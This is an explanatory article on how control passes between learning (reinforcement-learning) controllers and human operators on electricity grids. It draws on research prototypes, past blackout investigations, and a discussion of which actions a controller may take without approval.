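# Operator handoff and override when learning controllers run electricity grids

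## How a grid is controlled and where learning controllers are used today

An electricity grid carries power from generators to consumers through lines, cables, transformers and switches. The organisation that runs it, called the grid operator, keeps it within safe limits around the clock. Automatic devices do part of this work, and control room operators, who monitor the grid and give switching and dispatch instructions, do the rest. Since the late 2010s, researchers and some grid operators have been developing learning controllers, whose rules for choosing actions come from data or simulation rather than from an engineer's specification. Most use reinforcement learning (RL), which is training by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward.

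Such a controller raises two practical problems, handoff and override. Handoff is the transfer of control between the controller and a person, or between two controllers, in either direction. Override is when a person blocks, changes, pauses or ends what the controller does. How pressing these problems are depends on what learning controllers already do on real grids, which is much less than the word "deployed" in the research literature suggests.

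### Frequency, voltage and line loading

High-voltage transmission grids move power over long distances, and lower-voltage distribution grids deliver it locally. Operators of both must keep lines within their thermal limits, keep voltage in a safe range, and balance generation against load (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025, *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*).

Frequency reflects the balance between generation and consumption. Alternating current completes 50 cycles a second in Europe and China and 60 in North America. When consumption exceeds generation, the spinning generators slow down and the frequency falls across the whole connected grid. Voltage varies more locally, so it can drop in one district while the grid's frequency stays normal. Engineers usually state voltage "per unit", as a fraction of the nominal value, so 1.05 per unit on a 220-kilovolt line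 means 231 kilovolts. Line loading is the power a line carries as a fraction of its capacity. An overloaded line heats up, stretches and sags towards the ground.

Power spreads over all available paths in a grid according to the physics of the network, so operators cannot send it down a chosen line. When one line drops out, its share moves at once to the others. If that overloads a second line, which then drops out as well, the failure can cascade into a blackout. The N-1 rule guards against this by requiring the grid to stay within limits after the loss of any single component. For example, a grid breaks the rule if two identical parallel lines, each able to carry 100 megawatts, are each carrying 60. Neither line is overloaded, but losing either would put 120 megawatts on the other. Control room operators therefore spend much of the day dealing with overloads that would occur only if a component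 failed.

### Who acts, and how fast

Different devices and people work on different timescales. The times below are typical ones, and they vary from grid to grid.

| Time | What or who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Tens of milliseconds | Protection relays | A relay detects a fault and trips circuit breakers to isolate it |
| A fraction of a second to seconds | Remedial action schemes | A preset scheme trips or adjusts equipment when a defined event occurs |
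| Seconds | Governors and voltage regulators at each generator | Each machine corrects its own power output and terminal voltage |
| Every few seconds | Automatic generation control (AGC) | A central system adjusts power plants to hold frequency and scheduled exchanges with neighbouring grids |
| Minutes | Zonal voltage control; control room operators | Automatic systems regulate voltage at key points; people switch equipment and change plant output |
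| A quarter of an hour to a day | Grid-wide voltage optimisation; operators and planners | New voltage targets, maintenance switching, the next day's plan |

In the first four rows, people only set the devices up beforehand and suspend AGC when needed. Beyond that, they handle problems that cover a wide area, develop slowly and are hard to write down as a rule.

They do not see the grid directly. Substations send readings of voltage, power flow and breaker position every few seconds, and some readings arrive late, drop out or contradict each other. A state estimator turns them into one consistent picture. It searches for the set of voltages and phase angles x (a phase angle measures how far one point's alternating wave runs ahead of another's) that minimises

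Σ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² / σᵢ²

where zᵢ is a reading, hᵢ(x) is the value that the laws of power flow predict for that meter, and σᵢ is the meter's usual error. If the meters at the two ends of a short line read 100 and 90 megawatts, and the line can lose only one megawatt as heat, the estimator settles on a flow in between, closer to the better meter and to what neighbouring readings imply. A breaker wrongly reported as closed does more harm, since the estimator then fits good readings to a wrong map. The estimator runs inside the energy management system, the main software of a control room, and most learning controllers take their inputs from there, errors included.

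When operators see that a line is overloaded, or would be if some piece of equipment were lost, they have two main remedies. The first is redispatch, in which they order one plant to produce less and another, on the far side of the bottleneck, to produce more. This works, but the grid operator has to pay for it. The second is a topology action, which changes how lines connect at a substation. The operator can switch a line in or out, or split a substation by moving some of its connections from one busbar (a heavy conductor that joins them) to another. Splitting turns one node of the network into two, which changes how power flows.

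Topology actions cost almost nothing, as van der Sar and colleagues point out, but there are far too many to search. A substation with six connections and two busbars has 32 distinct arrangements, and ten such substations together have about 10¹⁵. Conventional optimisation methods struggle at that scale, so operators rely on experience. This difficulty is one of the main reasons for the interest in RL.

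### Reinforcement learning, through one voltage controller

*Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Diao, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes Grid Mind, the best-known early example. GEIRI North America, a research institute in California, developed it with funding from the State Grid Corporation of China. Grid Mind's task was to return every voltage on a small standard test grid, with 14 nodes and five generators, to between 0.95 and 1.05 per unit after a disturbance.

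At each step, the controller received an observation listing voltages, phase angles, and the power flowing on each line and transformer. Its action was to choose a new voltage set point for each of the five generators from 0.95, 0.975, 1.0, 1.025 and 1.05. Allowing any value for each generator would give 3,125 combinations. *Grid Mind* (Shi and Wang, 2019), a slide presentation of the same project, describes a version that chose among only the 120 combinations in which every generator has a different value.

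The reward was based on the resulting voltages. Those inside the normal band scored well and those outside it scored negatively, with a heavy penalty if the calculation found no stable solution. The final score was the average over the steps taken, so a controller that fixed the problem in one step scored higher than one that needed four.

The policy is the learned rule that maps observation to action. Grid Mind derived it from estimates Q(s, a) of how much total reward would follow from taking action a in situation s, and its policy was to take the action with the highest estimate. A neural network stored the estimates, and training corrected them after each step along the lines of

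Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the situation that followed, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in s′. The factor γ, below one, discounts later rewards, and α sets how far each new experience shifts the old estimate. The controller tries set points, mostly at random at first, and a simulator calculates the consequences. It learns which generator affects which voltage from these trials rather than from an engineer.

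The controller needed two attempts to clear the violations in the eighth training case, but in the five-thousandth it cleared six with a single action. Diao and colleagues then added random line outages and tested the trained controller on 10,000 fresh cases. It performed well apart from a sudden dip around case 4,100, which they traced to a random exploratory action that occurred because they had left a small exploration rate switched on. Such an action lowers the reward by a few points in a simulator, but on a real grid it would send an arbitrary command to five power plants.

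The task was also easier than it looked. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Electric Transmission Voltage Control* (2020) re-examined the experiment and found that low voltage never occurred. Even with every load at 120 per cent of normal, the lowest voltage on the test grid was about 1.01 per unit. The problem was instead that three generators started with set points above the permitted maximum. The controller had in effect learned two sets of set points, one or the other of which worked in every scenario, and an engineer could easily have written these down. The experiment demonstrates the method but provides little evidence about whether a grid needs it.

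### Grid2Op

Most research on topology actions uses Grid2Op, an open-source Python simulator from RTE, the French transmission grid operator. RTE provides it for Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of competitions it launched in 2019. Grid2Op simulates a grid in five-minute steps. At each step, the controller receives the state of the grid and may switch a line, rearrange a substation or redispatch generation. Grid2Op then calculates the new flows and returns a reward. Research groups can compare their results because they can all use the same grids and rules, but a simulator leaves out much that a control room has to deal with, such as bad measurements.

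In *Exploring grid topology reconfiguration using a simple deep reinforcement learning approach*, Subramanian, Viebahn and Tindemans (2020) trained an early controller on a single well-chosen scenario. It kept a 14-node grid running for a simulated week in 965 of 1,000 test scenarios. Learning controllers have done less well on larger and more realistic tasks. *RL2Grid* (2025), a benchmark that researchers built on RTE's simulation framework together with grid operators from France, Britain and Germany, concludes that existing RL methods struggle with the long horizons, uncertainty and hard physical limits of real grids.

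### What is in use in late 2026

Claims that learning controllers have been deployed are easier to sort by what happens to the controller's output. In simulation research, every command goes to a computer model of a grid. In an advisory system, the controller sends proposals to an operator on shift, who decides whether to carry them out. In a closed-loop trial, commands reach real equipment without a person approving each one, but only within a limited area or period. Routine closed-loop control works the same way but is a normal, permanent part of operations. Shadow mode, in which a controller runs on live data but its outputs are only recorded, counts here as simulation because the real grid never responds to the commands.

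**Grid Mind in Jiangsu.** In the 2019 design, human operators would verify each suggested action before anyone carried it out. Shi and Wang presented this as a temporary stage. Grid Mind would assist operators in the medium term and become the core of a "power system operation ROBOT" in the long term.

Diao, Shi and colleagues (2020) report in *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* that they installed a software prototype in the control centre of State Grid's Jiangsu company in November 2019. The prototype used a newer learning algorithm and exchanged data with the energy management system every five minutes. They tested it on the high-voltage grid of the city of Zhangjiagang, which had 45 substations, five power plants and about 100 lines. The aim was to cut transmission losses without breaking voltage or line limits. Over six weeks they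 collected 7,249 snapshots of the grid. They report valid controls in 99.41 per cent of cases and an average loss reduction of 3.6 per cent. Of the 1,019 snapshots with voltage violations, the controller fully resolved the violations in 1,014 and reduced them in the other five.

These strong results come from simulation, not from the controller running Zhangjiagang's generators. They are at the most realistic end of simulation research because the controller received live data, but a calculated grid responded to its actions. The paper's conclusion describes the evidence as numerical simulations in a real-time operational environment. Elsewhere, the paper says that the controller adjusts the set points of 12 generators every five minutes, which reads like live operation. But its closing pages mention a separate pilot, then under way, to apply the controls "in a closed-loop form" by switching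 capacitors and reactors in a small zone, which would make little sense if the main system were already closed-loop. No published results from that pilot have been found.

The test also has a weakness, because the team made two extra copies of the data and shuffled everything before setting aside a fifth for testing. About 96 per cent of the test entries therefore appear to have had an identical copy in the training set, so the test is little guide to performance in unfamiliar conditions. If the 99.41 per cent refers to all 7,249 snapshots, about 43 had no valid control, or about one a day. That is an excellent score for research, but a control room would need to know what takes over on each of those occasions.

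A second prototype followed in the control centre of a province in East China. *Perspectives on Soft Actor–Critic (SAC)-Aided Operational Control Strategies for Modern Power Systems* (2025) describes tests on about 9,000 snapshots for voltage and 51,891 for line loading, the latter from January to July 2020. In the line-loading study, the controller could adjust 150 generators and learned to keep five vulnerable corridors below 90 per cent of their limits in at most three steps. When the controller handled voltage and losses together, it cleared every voltage violation in testing and cut losses by about 1 per cent.

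This comparison is more demanding than the Zhangjiagang one because the learned actions were added to the province's conventional automatic voltage control, which was already running. The results are again simulation on real data, because the control centre's own software calculated the effect of each action. A power-flow calculation checks each action before it goes ahead, rather than a human operator as in Grid Mind, and this difference matters for override. This kind of check is called a safety filter, which is software that rejects or alters actions predicted to break a limit.

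Five years after the first Grid Mind paper, *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems* (2024) stated that real-world application in grid operations "remains underexplored". Di Shi, one of Grid Mind's developers, worked on the 2024 paper with the New England grid operator.

**Advice to operators.** The main European effort is AINETUS, a set of open-source components for an AI assistant in the control room. It comes out of AI4REALNET, a research project of about four million euros that runs from October 2023 to March 2027. Contributors to AINETUS include RTE and TenneT, the Dutch and German transmission operator. LF Energy's *AINETUS* page describes RL controllers that recommend topology actions and redispatch to relieve congestion, and tools that explain a recommendation and estimate its uncertainty. Voltage control is only a planned use.

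One of the components tries to predict when the RL controller will fail. Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* adds that one of the project's two grid use cases covers the move from simulation to real operation, including alerting the operator when the data are too poor for full autonomy. AINETUS thus treats handoff as part of the product, which the Grid Mind papers hardly do.

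AINETUS is still an early project, and LF Energy, the open-source foundation that hosts it, lists it at the "sandbox" stage. In the presentation *AINETUS*, Bessa, the project's coordinator, planned to integrate the components on a virtual machine at RTE in April 2026, with further releases up to March 2027. That is a test installation, and the project has not yet documented control room operators using its advice on shift. Its purpose places it in the advice category, but the evidence for it so far comes from simulation. TenneT also has its own tool, GridOptions, which suggests topology actions to its operators.

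Much of the AI that control rooms use is not RL. ERCOT, which runs the grid that serves about 90 per cent of the Texas load, uses machine learning to forecast battery charge levels and how much power large flexible consumers will draw. It is also developing a tool to detect anomalies in market prices. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) lists RL only among possible uses, and attributes slow adoption partly to the difficulty of explaining what such models do. Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, reports that the US Energy Department's Genesis Mission is funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time, though funding does not mean that the tools are in use.

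The same caution applies to Chinese announcements. China Daily (2025) describes a "virtual chief dispatcher" called Qihang at the grid company in Jiaxing, which helped a dispatcher deal with a tripped line. Its listed functions are detecting anomalies, placing voice calls, writing switching tickets and sending out work orders. These are advisory and clerical tasks, and none requires RL. Xinhua's *China leverages AI to accelerate power sector's intelligent transformation* (2026) reports that an AI model at a 10-gigawatt hydro, wind and solar base in Sichuan cut the work of forecasting river inflow and planning operations from one or two hours to about ten minutes. This helps planners, but it does not put a learned policy in control of switches.

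**Closed-loop trials.** The nearest thing to a documented trial is a pilot in Xinchang County, in China's Zhejiang province. Xinhua, the state news agency, reports that State Grid's Zhejiang company launched the pilot with a dispatch controller that uses RL. On a June day, solar output surged and power began to flow backwards through the local grid. The controller sent commands to stop hydropower units and changed the operating mode of two 35-kilovolt and three 10-kilovolt lines, which ended the reverse flow.

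If the account is accurate, a learning controller acted on real equipment, changing the grid's topology as well as generation. But the only evidence is one state media report of one successful event. A grid operator elsewhere would want to know whether a dispatcher approved the commands or could have stopped them, how often the controller has acted since, and what mistakes it has made. The voltage level also matters because these are local lines, where a mistake would affect a district and not a province.

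**Routine closed-loop control.** None of the organisations and projects above documents an RL controller that routinely runs part of a public grid, so nobody can yet point to years of operating experience with handoff and override of a learning controller on a grid. Such a controller may still exist, because utilities have no general duty to publish such things and a small installation on a distribution grid could easily go unnoticed.

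The Jiangsu controller computes an action in under 20 milliseconds, but it receives new grid data only every five minutes, and Grid2Op also works in five-minute steps, so a person often has time to review a proposed action before it takes effect. The controls that already act without human approval are older ones: relays, remedial action schemes and AGC. Practical experience of switching automation off and taking over from it comes from these older controls.

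## How older automatic controls hand back to people, and how that has failed

How people take back control from these older devices depends mostly on how much time they have. A control room operator can suspend AGC at any moment, but has to decide about a remedial action scheme in advance and has almost no choice with a protection relay.

### Suspending and restoring AGC

AGC works from a single number, the area control error (ACE) of the area that one grid operator balances:

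ACE = (actual net export − scheduled net export) + K × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

Exports are in megawatts, and K, in megawatts per hertz, sets how strongly the area should respond to frequency. Suppose an area with a K of 3,000 exports 60 megawatts more than planned while the frequency is 0.02 hertz low. At that frequency, it should export an extra 3,000 × 0.02 = 60 megawatts to help its neighbours, so its error is 60 − 60 = 0 and AGC does not change its plants' output. If the frequency were on target, the error would be +60 and AGC would reduce their output.

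An operator can suspend AGC for the whole area or take a single plant off it. Neither step trips any equipment. The plants normally hold their last set points, their governors keep responding to frequency, and the operator makes further changes by phone or by entering set points. Neighbouring areas also keep supporting the frequency in the meantime, so this is among the least disruptive handoffs on a grid. On the afternoon of the 2003 North American blackout, the Ohio utility FirstEnergy lost AGC for 14 minutes and later for another 13, and ran a backup controller for part of the first gap. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's official report, *August 14th Blackout*, found no apparent harm from either gap.

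AGC also suspends itself, under conditions that differ between grids. Typical triggers are the loss of every valid frequency reading, a missing reading from a tie-line (a line to a neighbouring area) with no substitute, and an error too large to be believable. A very large frequency deviation can also trigger suspension, since it suggests that the grid has split and that the formula no longer describes the area. These tests don't catch wrong readings that look plausible. NERC's *Standard BAL-005-0* (2005), an early rule from the body that sets North American reliability standards, required grid operators to flag missing or bad data on the operator's display and to test AGC's backup power periodically.

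Restoring AGC takes more care than suspending it. The operator first finds out why it stopped, then repairs or replaces the bad reading and checks the recalculated error against another source. The software should start from each plant's current output, because if it starts from the set points it held before the suspension, plant output will jump. It should also discard any error it accumulated during the suspension. Many operators then return plants to automatic control in stages and watch whether the error shrinks.

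### Arming a remedial action scheme

A remedial action scheme acts only if it is armed when its defined event occurs, such as the loss of two particular lines. Operators arm some schemes by hand, following planners' tables, and other schemes arm themselves when a measured flow passes a threshold.

The conditions can be very specific. AESO's *Major WECC Remedial Action Schemes*, a list from Alberta's grid operator, includes a Colorado scheme that trips a smaller parallel line if a 345-kilovolt line is lost, but only while a nearby plant is producing more than 60 megawatts. Arming a scheme only when the grid needs it limits the damage from false triggers. GE Vernova's *Wide Area Special Protection*, a manufacturer's paper, describes an interim scheme that was always armed to cut load whenever frequency fell to 59.75 hertz. It could have cut off customers for reasons unrelated to the generator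 losses it was meant to address. The engineers wanted logic that measured how much the generators were producing and armed only the matching amount of load.

Disarming a scheme can force a plant to cut its output. PacifiCorp's Jim Bridger power plant in Wyoming sends much of its output west over a few long lines. If a fault takes out one of them, a scheme trips the excess generation faster than any person could, which lets operators load the lines more heavily the rest of the time. According to *Upgrading PacifiCorp's Jim Bridger RAS to Include Wind Generation* (2021), the scheme calculates its arming levels from current outages and the type and location of each credible fault. If the scheme is lost for any reason, the plant must cut its output to 1,300 megawatts.

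Operators at Jim Bridger can therefore switch the automation off if they also give up the extra power that it made safe to carry. Western North America once had a similar general rule. When a scheme misoperated and the remaining protection was inadequate, WECC, the region's reliability body, gave the owner 22 hours to repair it (WECC 2007). If the repair took longer, the owner had to take the affected equipment out of service and lower the limit on the rest of the path. A learning controller that lets a grid run closer to its limits would create the same dependence. Its operators would hesitate to switch it off unless they had an equivalent of the 1,300-megawatt figure, worked out beforehand.

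### Why relays and load shedding act alone

A short circuit can destroy a transformer or bring down a line. A relay typically clears it within about a tenth of a second, which is less time than a person needs to notice an alarm.

Automatic load shedding has slightly more time. It disconnects blocks of customers when frequency falls past set levels, so that the rest of the grid survives. Just after a sudden shortfall, frequency falls at a rate of roughly

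f₀ × ΔP / (2H)

where f₀ is the nominal frequency, ΔP is the shortfall as a fraction of the running generators' capacity, and H, in seconds, measures the energy stored in their rotation. For a 50-hertz grid with an H of 4 seconds and a 10 per cent shortfall, that is about 0.6 hertz a second. Without any response from governors, frequency would reach 49 hertz in 1.6 seconds.

People control these devices before and after they act. Engineers choose the settings, crews block a relay while they work on it, and operators decide when to reconnect a line or a district. Nobody can stop a relay as it acts, which is a drawback because each relay protects its own piece of equipment regardless of the effect on other equipment. In 2003 the cascade spread as relays tripped one line and generator after another to prevent physical damage. Slower relays would have left more lines in service for a while, at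 the risk of wrecking equipment that takes months to replace.

### August 2003: silent alarms and a trigger left off

Official investigations of four events, none of which involved a learning controller, show how the handover from automation to people has failed. Three kinds of fault recur: the automation itself does harm, people lack information about it or get wrong information, and someone returns a tool to service without confirming that it works.

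The blackout of 14 August 2003 began in FirstEnergy's part of Ohio and spread across much of the north-eastern United States and Ontario. FirstEnergy ran its own grid, and MISO, the Midwest's reliability coordinator, monitored the wider region and was supposed to warn of trouble.

| Time | Equipment and software | People |
|---|---|---|
| 12:15 | MISO's state estimator gives a bad result because it wrongly treats a disconnected line as in service | An analyst turns off the trigger that runs it every five minutes, in order to find the fault |
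| 13:07 | The estimator and the N-1 check both work when run by hand | The analyst forgets to turn the trigger back on and goes to lunch |
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm software stalls | Nobody notices |
| 14:40 | With its trigger back on, MISO's estimator fails again, because another line tripped at 14:02 and the model still shows it in service | MISO staff look for the cause |
| 14:41–14:54 | The alarm server fails, the stalled software moves to the backup server, and that fails too | Automatic pages reach FirstEnergy's IT staff, who do not tell the control room |
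| 15:05 | A 345-kilovolt line touches a tree and trips | Neither FirstEnergy nor MISO notices |
| 15:08 | The main server restarts and passes its checks, but the alarms stay frozen | IT staff do not ask the operators whether alarms are arriving |
| 15:32 | A second 345-kilovolt line touches a tree and trips | MISO phones FirstEnergy at 15:36 about an overload |
| 15:41 | A third line trips for good; MISO's estimator solves at last | At 15:42 a FirstEnergy operator tells IT that something is wrong |
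| 16:06 | The Sammis-Star line trips and the cascade begins | |

FirstEnergy's operators could still switch breakers remotely, and their system kept collecting valid measurements. But they had no direct sign that the alarms had stopped, because an absence of alarms is also normal when the grid is running well. The indirect clues included screens that took up to 59 seconds to refresh instead of the usual one to three, and pens that drew flat lines on some paper charts. Nobody in the control room is known to have reported the charts.

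People outside FirstEnergy's control room noticed signs of trouble first. AEP, the neighbouring utility, phoned at 14:32 about a line that had tripped and reclosed five minutes earlier, and called again at 15:19. The FirstEnergy operator answered that there had been no alarms, so there was no problem. At 15:42, 88 minutes after the last valid alarm, another operator told IT staff that "nothing seems to be updating on the computers".

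FirstEnergy had time to act after the loss of the first line at 15:05. That loss put the grid in breach of the N-1 rule, and the company had 30 minutes to restore it to a secure state. According to the Task Force, cutting load around Cleveland and Akron before 15:41 might not have saved the third line, which was already touching a tree, but it would have kept Sammis-Star in service. By 15:46 the only remedy left was to cut at least 1,500 megawatts, and it may already have been too late for that.

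Two of the failures happened when a tool came back into service. MISO's analyst got correct results by hand and wrongly concluded that the estimator was working normally again. FirstEnergy's IT staff saw that every process was running and wrongly concluded that the alarms were working. Sending a test alarm to an operator's screen would have exposed the alarm failure in seconds. A restarted learning controller could mislead staff in the same way, because it can run without errors while it reads stale data or sends commands that no equipment receives.

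When the operators did learn of the alarm failure, they carried on without alarms. A full restart would have fixed the problem, but it would also have taken away most of their remaining tools for an unknown length of time, and they judged the grid too precarious for that.

NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) traces the causes to decisions and omissions by people and organisations, such as failing to trim trees, and objects to blaming the software at all. That is fair as an account of responsibility, since FirstEnergy could have bought a monitor for its alarm system and had not. But the distinction between human and software failures matters less to a designer, who has to assume that somebody will forget a switch.

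FMLink's *Improved state estimator gives Midwest ISO comprehensive view of power grid* (2004) reports that MISO had a new state estimator running by the end of 2003. NERC's later standard, *IRO-018-1(i)*, requires every reliability coordinator to have a monitor that notifies its operators when the alarm processor fails.

### September 2011: a scheme that coordinators did not know about

The outage of 8 September 2011 in Arizona, Southern California and northern Mexico developed over 11 minutes and left about 2.7 million customers without power, according to the *FERC/NERC Staff Report on the September 8, 2011 Blackout* (2012). It bears on handoff because two automatic schemes worked as programmed and together made the outage worse.

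*September 8, 2011 Pacific Southwest Blackout Causes and Recommendations* (Mirheydar, 2012) traces the blackout to a single 500-kilovolt line that tripped during maintenance work. San Diego was importing almost half its power, and the flow moved onto other routes, including Path 44, the corridor from the north past the San Onofre nuclear plant. A separation scheme there was set to cut the corridor at about 8,000 amps. *Factsheet sequence of events* (2012) gives the final steps. After several more failures, the current on Path 44 was 7,800 amps. At 15:37:55 another line tripped, pushing extra load onto a link called the S Line, and the S Line's remedial action scheme tripped generation at Imperial Valley. San Diego then drew still more power over Path 44, where the current rose as high as 9,500 amps. By 15:38:21 the separation scheme had cut San Diego, Yuma and part of Baja California off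 from the rest of the grid, and the island collapsed.

According to NYSRC's *San Diego Blackout Presentation* (2023), neither WECC, then the region's reliability coordinator, nor the California grid operator knew that the separation scheme existed, and nobody monitored it. A rising current on Path 44 would have looked to them like an overload, which operators can normally tolerate for a while. They could not have known that another 200 amps would cut off a whole region. Any useful action, such as starting local plants or cutting some load, had to come in the minutes before 15:37:55, because after that they had only 26 seconds.

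WECC's *September 8, 2011 Outage Event Response* reports that the official inquiry made 27 recommendations. A learning controller on such a grid would face the same problem as the operators did. If its simulator leaves out a neighbour's scheme, it will learn to treat 8,100 amps as only slightly worse than 7,900.

### January 2019: a frozen reading

*Continental Europe Significant Frequency Deviations* (2019), by the association of European transmission operators, ENTSO-E, describes a failure in January 2019 in which automatic control acted incorrectly for 44 hours and operators looking for the cause could not find it. The report's "load frequency controller" is the European counterpart of AGC.

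| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 January, 13:25 | A telecommunication line between an Austrian and a German substation fails. The readings for four tie-lines freeze at a total German export of 723 megawatts |
| Overnight | German wind output falls from 34 gigawatts towards 4, and the real flow on the four lines reverses |
| 10 January, 10:00 | The German operator Amprion, which monitors frequency for the region, notices that it has been slightly low since the day before |
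| 17:00 | TenneT Germany, whose controller has the frozen reading, checks its inputs and finds nothing wrong |
| 21:02 | Frequency reaches 49.808 hertz. France automatically cuts 1,700 megawatts of industrial load |
| 23:00 | TenneT phones its neighbours to compare tie-line flows. They match |
| 11 January, 09:37 | TenneT finds and corrects the frozen reading |

At the extreme, Germany was importing 330 megawatts over the four lines while the controller calculated area control error as if Germany were exporting 723. This produced a false surplus of about 1,000 megawatts, and the controller turned German plants down to remove it. That left a real shortage, which the controller displayed as perfect balance. An error of 500 megawatts shifts the European grid's frequency by roughly 0.02 hertz, so the effect was small and easy to miss.

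TenneT's checks failed for two reasons. The controller was supposed to receive two independent readings for each line, but a device somewhere upstream split a single reading into two, so the readings matched exactly when staff compared them at 17:00. In the phone calls at 23:00, TenneT's staff checked the right lines but read out values from the main monitoring system. Those values came from correct measurements at another substation, and the controller was using different ones. Nobody found the fault until the third day, when someone compared the controller's inputs with the flows in the monitoring system.

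The frequency fell to 49.808 hertz when a large dip at 21:02 added to a deviation of about 0.06 hertz caused by the frozen reading. Such dips occur every evening and last some minutes, as power plants change their schedules on the hour. ENTSO-E's recommendations deal at length with the hourly dips, but Eurelectric (2019), which represents the electricity industry, objected that the frozen reading was the actual cause. Both were needed for the low point. For handoff, though, Eurelectric has the better case, because the dips were familiar but nobody knew that the false reading had used up the margin for them.

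At any time in those 44 hours, operators had the authority and the means to replace the bad value or suspend TenneT's controller, but they did not know which controller was at fault. Operators elsewhere could respond only to the resulting low frequency. Those in Serbia kept a 300-megawatt unit running past its planned stop. After the frequency reached its lowest point, five grid operators agreed that each would add 200 megawatts if it dropped again.

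According to ENTSO-E's *Long Lasting Frequency Deviations* (2021), the two readings for each line must now come from different sources over different communication paths. Recommended practice includes raising an alarm when a reading has barely moved for about a minute, and comparing each measurement with the state estimator's value so that the controller can exclude suspicious ones. The operator can also replace or deactivate a suspicious measurement by hand.

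Another alarm uses clocks that count the grid's cycles. It goes off if a clock gains or loses more than six seconds in four hours. At 49.97 hertz, a clock loses about 8.6 seconds in that time. In 2019 such a clock lost 29 seconds before anyone noticed. The alarm detects a problem even when every individual reading looks normal, and it does not depend on the faulty controller. Long-lasting frequency deviations have continued despite these measures. According to NESO, Britain's system operator, they caused Continental Europe to miss its frequency quality target for 2023, though such deviations can also have other causes.

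A learning controller that takes in hundreds of measurements is at least as vulnerable to inaccurate measurements as older automatic controls are. Its actions may be sensible for the grid those measurements describe, and neither its reward nor its display will show that the real grid is different.

### April 2025: the slow half of voltage control

On 28 April 2025 continental Spain and Portugal lost all power. ENTSO-E calls it the most severe European blackout in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage. A panel of 49 experts, led by two from unaffected grid operators, published ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* in March 2026. The details below come mainly from that report and the briefing that accompanied it.

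Controlling voltage largely means controlling reactive power, the part of the power flow that swings back and forth between equipment without doing useful work. Voltage rises where there is too much of it and falls where there is too little. In Spain three groups of equipment were supposed to keep it in balance:

- Conventional power plants adjusted their reactive power automatically. The rules asked them to follow a reference value 75 per cent of the time, said nothing about how fast they should respond, and set no financial penalty. Some plants fell short.
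- Many wind and solar plants ran at a fixed power factor, which ties reactive power to output. A plant set to absorb 20 units of reactive power for every 100 megawatts absorbs 10 when its output halves and none when it trips, whatever the voltage is doing.
- Operators switched shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power and so lower the voltage, by hand.

The voltage began to vary noticeably at 10:30. Later, power started to oscillate across the grid, and French and Spanish operators damped the oscillations with an agreed set of measures. These measures also left lines more lightly loaded, which raises voltage. Operators had disconnected some reactors because the voltage was low during the oscillations. They then began to reconnect them, which helped to steady the voltage until 12:32. About 58 per cent of the reactor capacity was connected at that point, and there was no time to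 connect the rest.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 megawatts of generation disconnect around Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts disconnect around Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 megawatts disconnect in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls and the peninsula loses step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

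Each plant that tripped had been absorbing reactive power, so its loss raised the voltage further and tripped more plants. Many plants had protection settings that departed from the rules or did not suit the grid. Spain also left little margin below the level at which generators disconnect, because it allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its 400-kilovolt grid, compared with 420 in Portugal. Automatic load shedding then worked as designed but could not help, because it is meant to correct a shortage of generation, and cutting load tends to raise the voltage.

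The operators had been given a task that a person can manage when voltage changes over minutes, but that day it changed in seconds. They saw the voltage moving and were responding to it, so missing information was not the main failure. They also did not switch off or override an automatic control that could have saved the grid. According to Power Magazine's account of the final report, reconnecting the reactors required decisions and processing time that the operators did not have. Their last real chance came before 12:32:57, and the best remedies, such as faster automatic voltage control at the plants, would have had to be in place long before that day.

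Ineffective voltage control was the central problem in the Iberian blackout. Wind and solar plants contributed because of how they were set up and because the rules required too little of them. Some early commentary instead blamed too much renewable energy or too little inertia, the stored rotational energy that slows a fall in frequency. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) rejects both explanations and quotes the panel's finding that even much higher inertia would not have kept Spain synchronised with the rest of the European grid.

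The panel recommended tighter voltage control by generators, consistent protection settings, better detection of oscillations, and defence plans that can handle fast voltage changes. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) says that the technology for this already exists but that regulators will have to adapt their rules. Automatic reactor switching is ordinary, and WECC does not count it as a remedial action scheme when it replaces manual switching for voltage regulation.

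Voltage control is also what Grid Mind and its successors were trained for, and such a controller might have kept more reactors connected during the morning. It would not have stopped the cascade, because the Jiangsu prototype received new data every five minutes and the lines to France were lost only 24 seconds after the first plants tripped.

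## Deciding what the controller may do alone and who may overrule it

Before a learning controller goes live, the grid operator must decide which actions it may take without approval and who can stop or change them. The controller's operating envelope is the range of grid conditions and actions within which it has authority to act. In April 2025, events on Spain's grid moved too fast for the people who had to switch reactors manually. A grid operator can also make the opposite mistake of giving software a decision that a person has ample time to make.

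### Four ways to divide the work

Suppose a forecast shows that a line will overload at 14:00, and the controller finds that splitting one substation would prevent it. The grid operator can let the controller use that result in four ways:

- Advice only: the controller displays the result, and the control room operator decides what to do and does any switching through the usual system.
- Action after approval: the operator confirms the proposal, and the software then sends the switching commands.
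- Action unless vetoed: the software announces the action, starts a countdown, and acts at the end of it unless the operator objects.
- Action with later review: the software acts at once and records what it did, and someone examines the record afterwards.

The difference between approval and veto matters when the operator is busy with something else. If the controller needs approval to split a substation, it does nothing and the line overloads, whereas if the operator only has a veto, the controller splits the substation even if that is a mistake.

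Which default is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In an invented example, one proposal in 100 is harmful, and carrying it out does 50 times as much harm as missing a good one. Over 100 unattended proposals, carrying out all of them does 50 units of harm and ignoring all of them does 99, so veto is the better default. If the ratio is 200 instead of 50, carrying them all out does 200 units of harm, and approval is better. Switching a capacitor at the wrong moment does little damage, but a badly chosen split at a major substation could start a cascade. The same controller can therefore reasonably have different permissions for different equipment.

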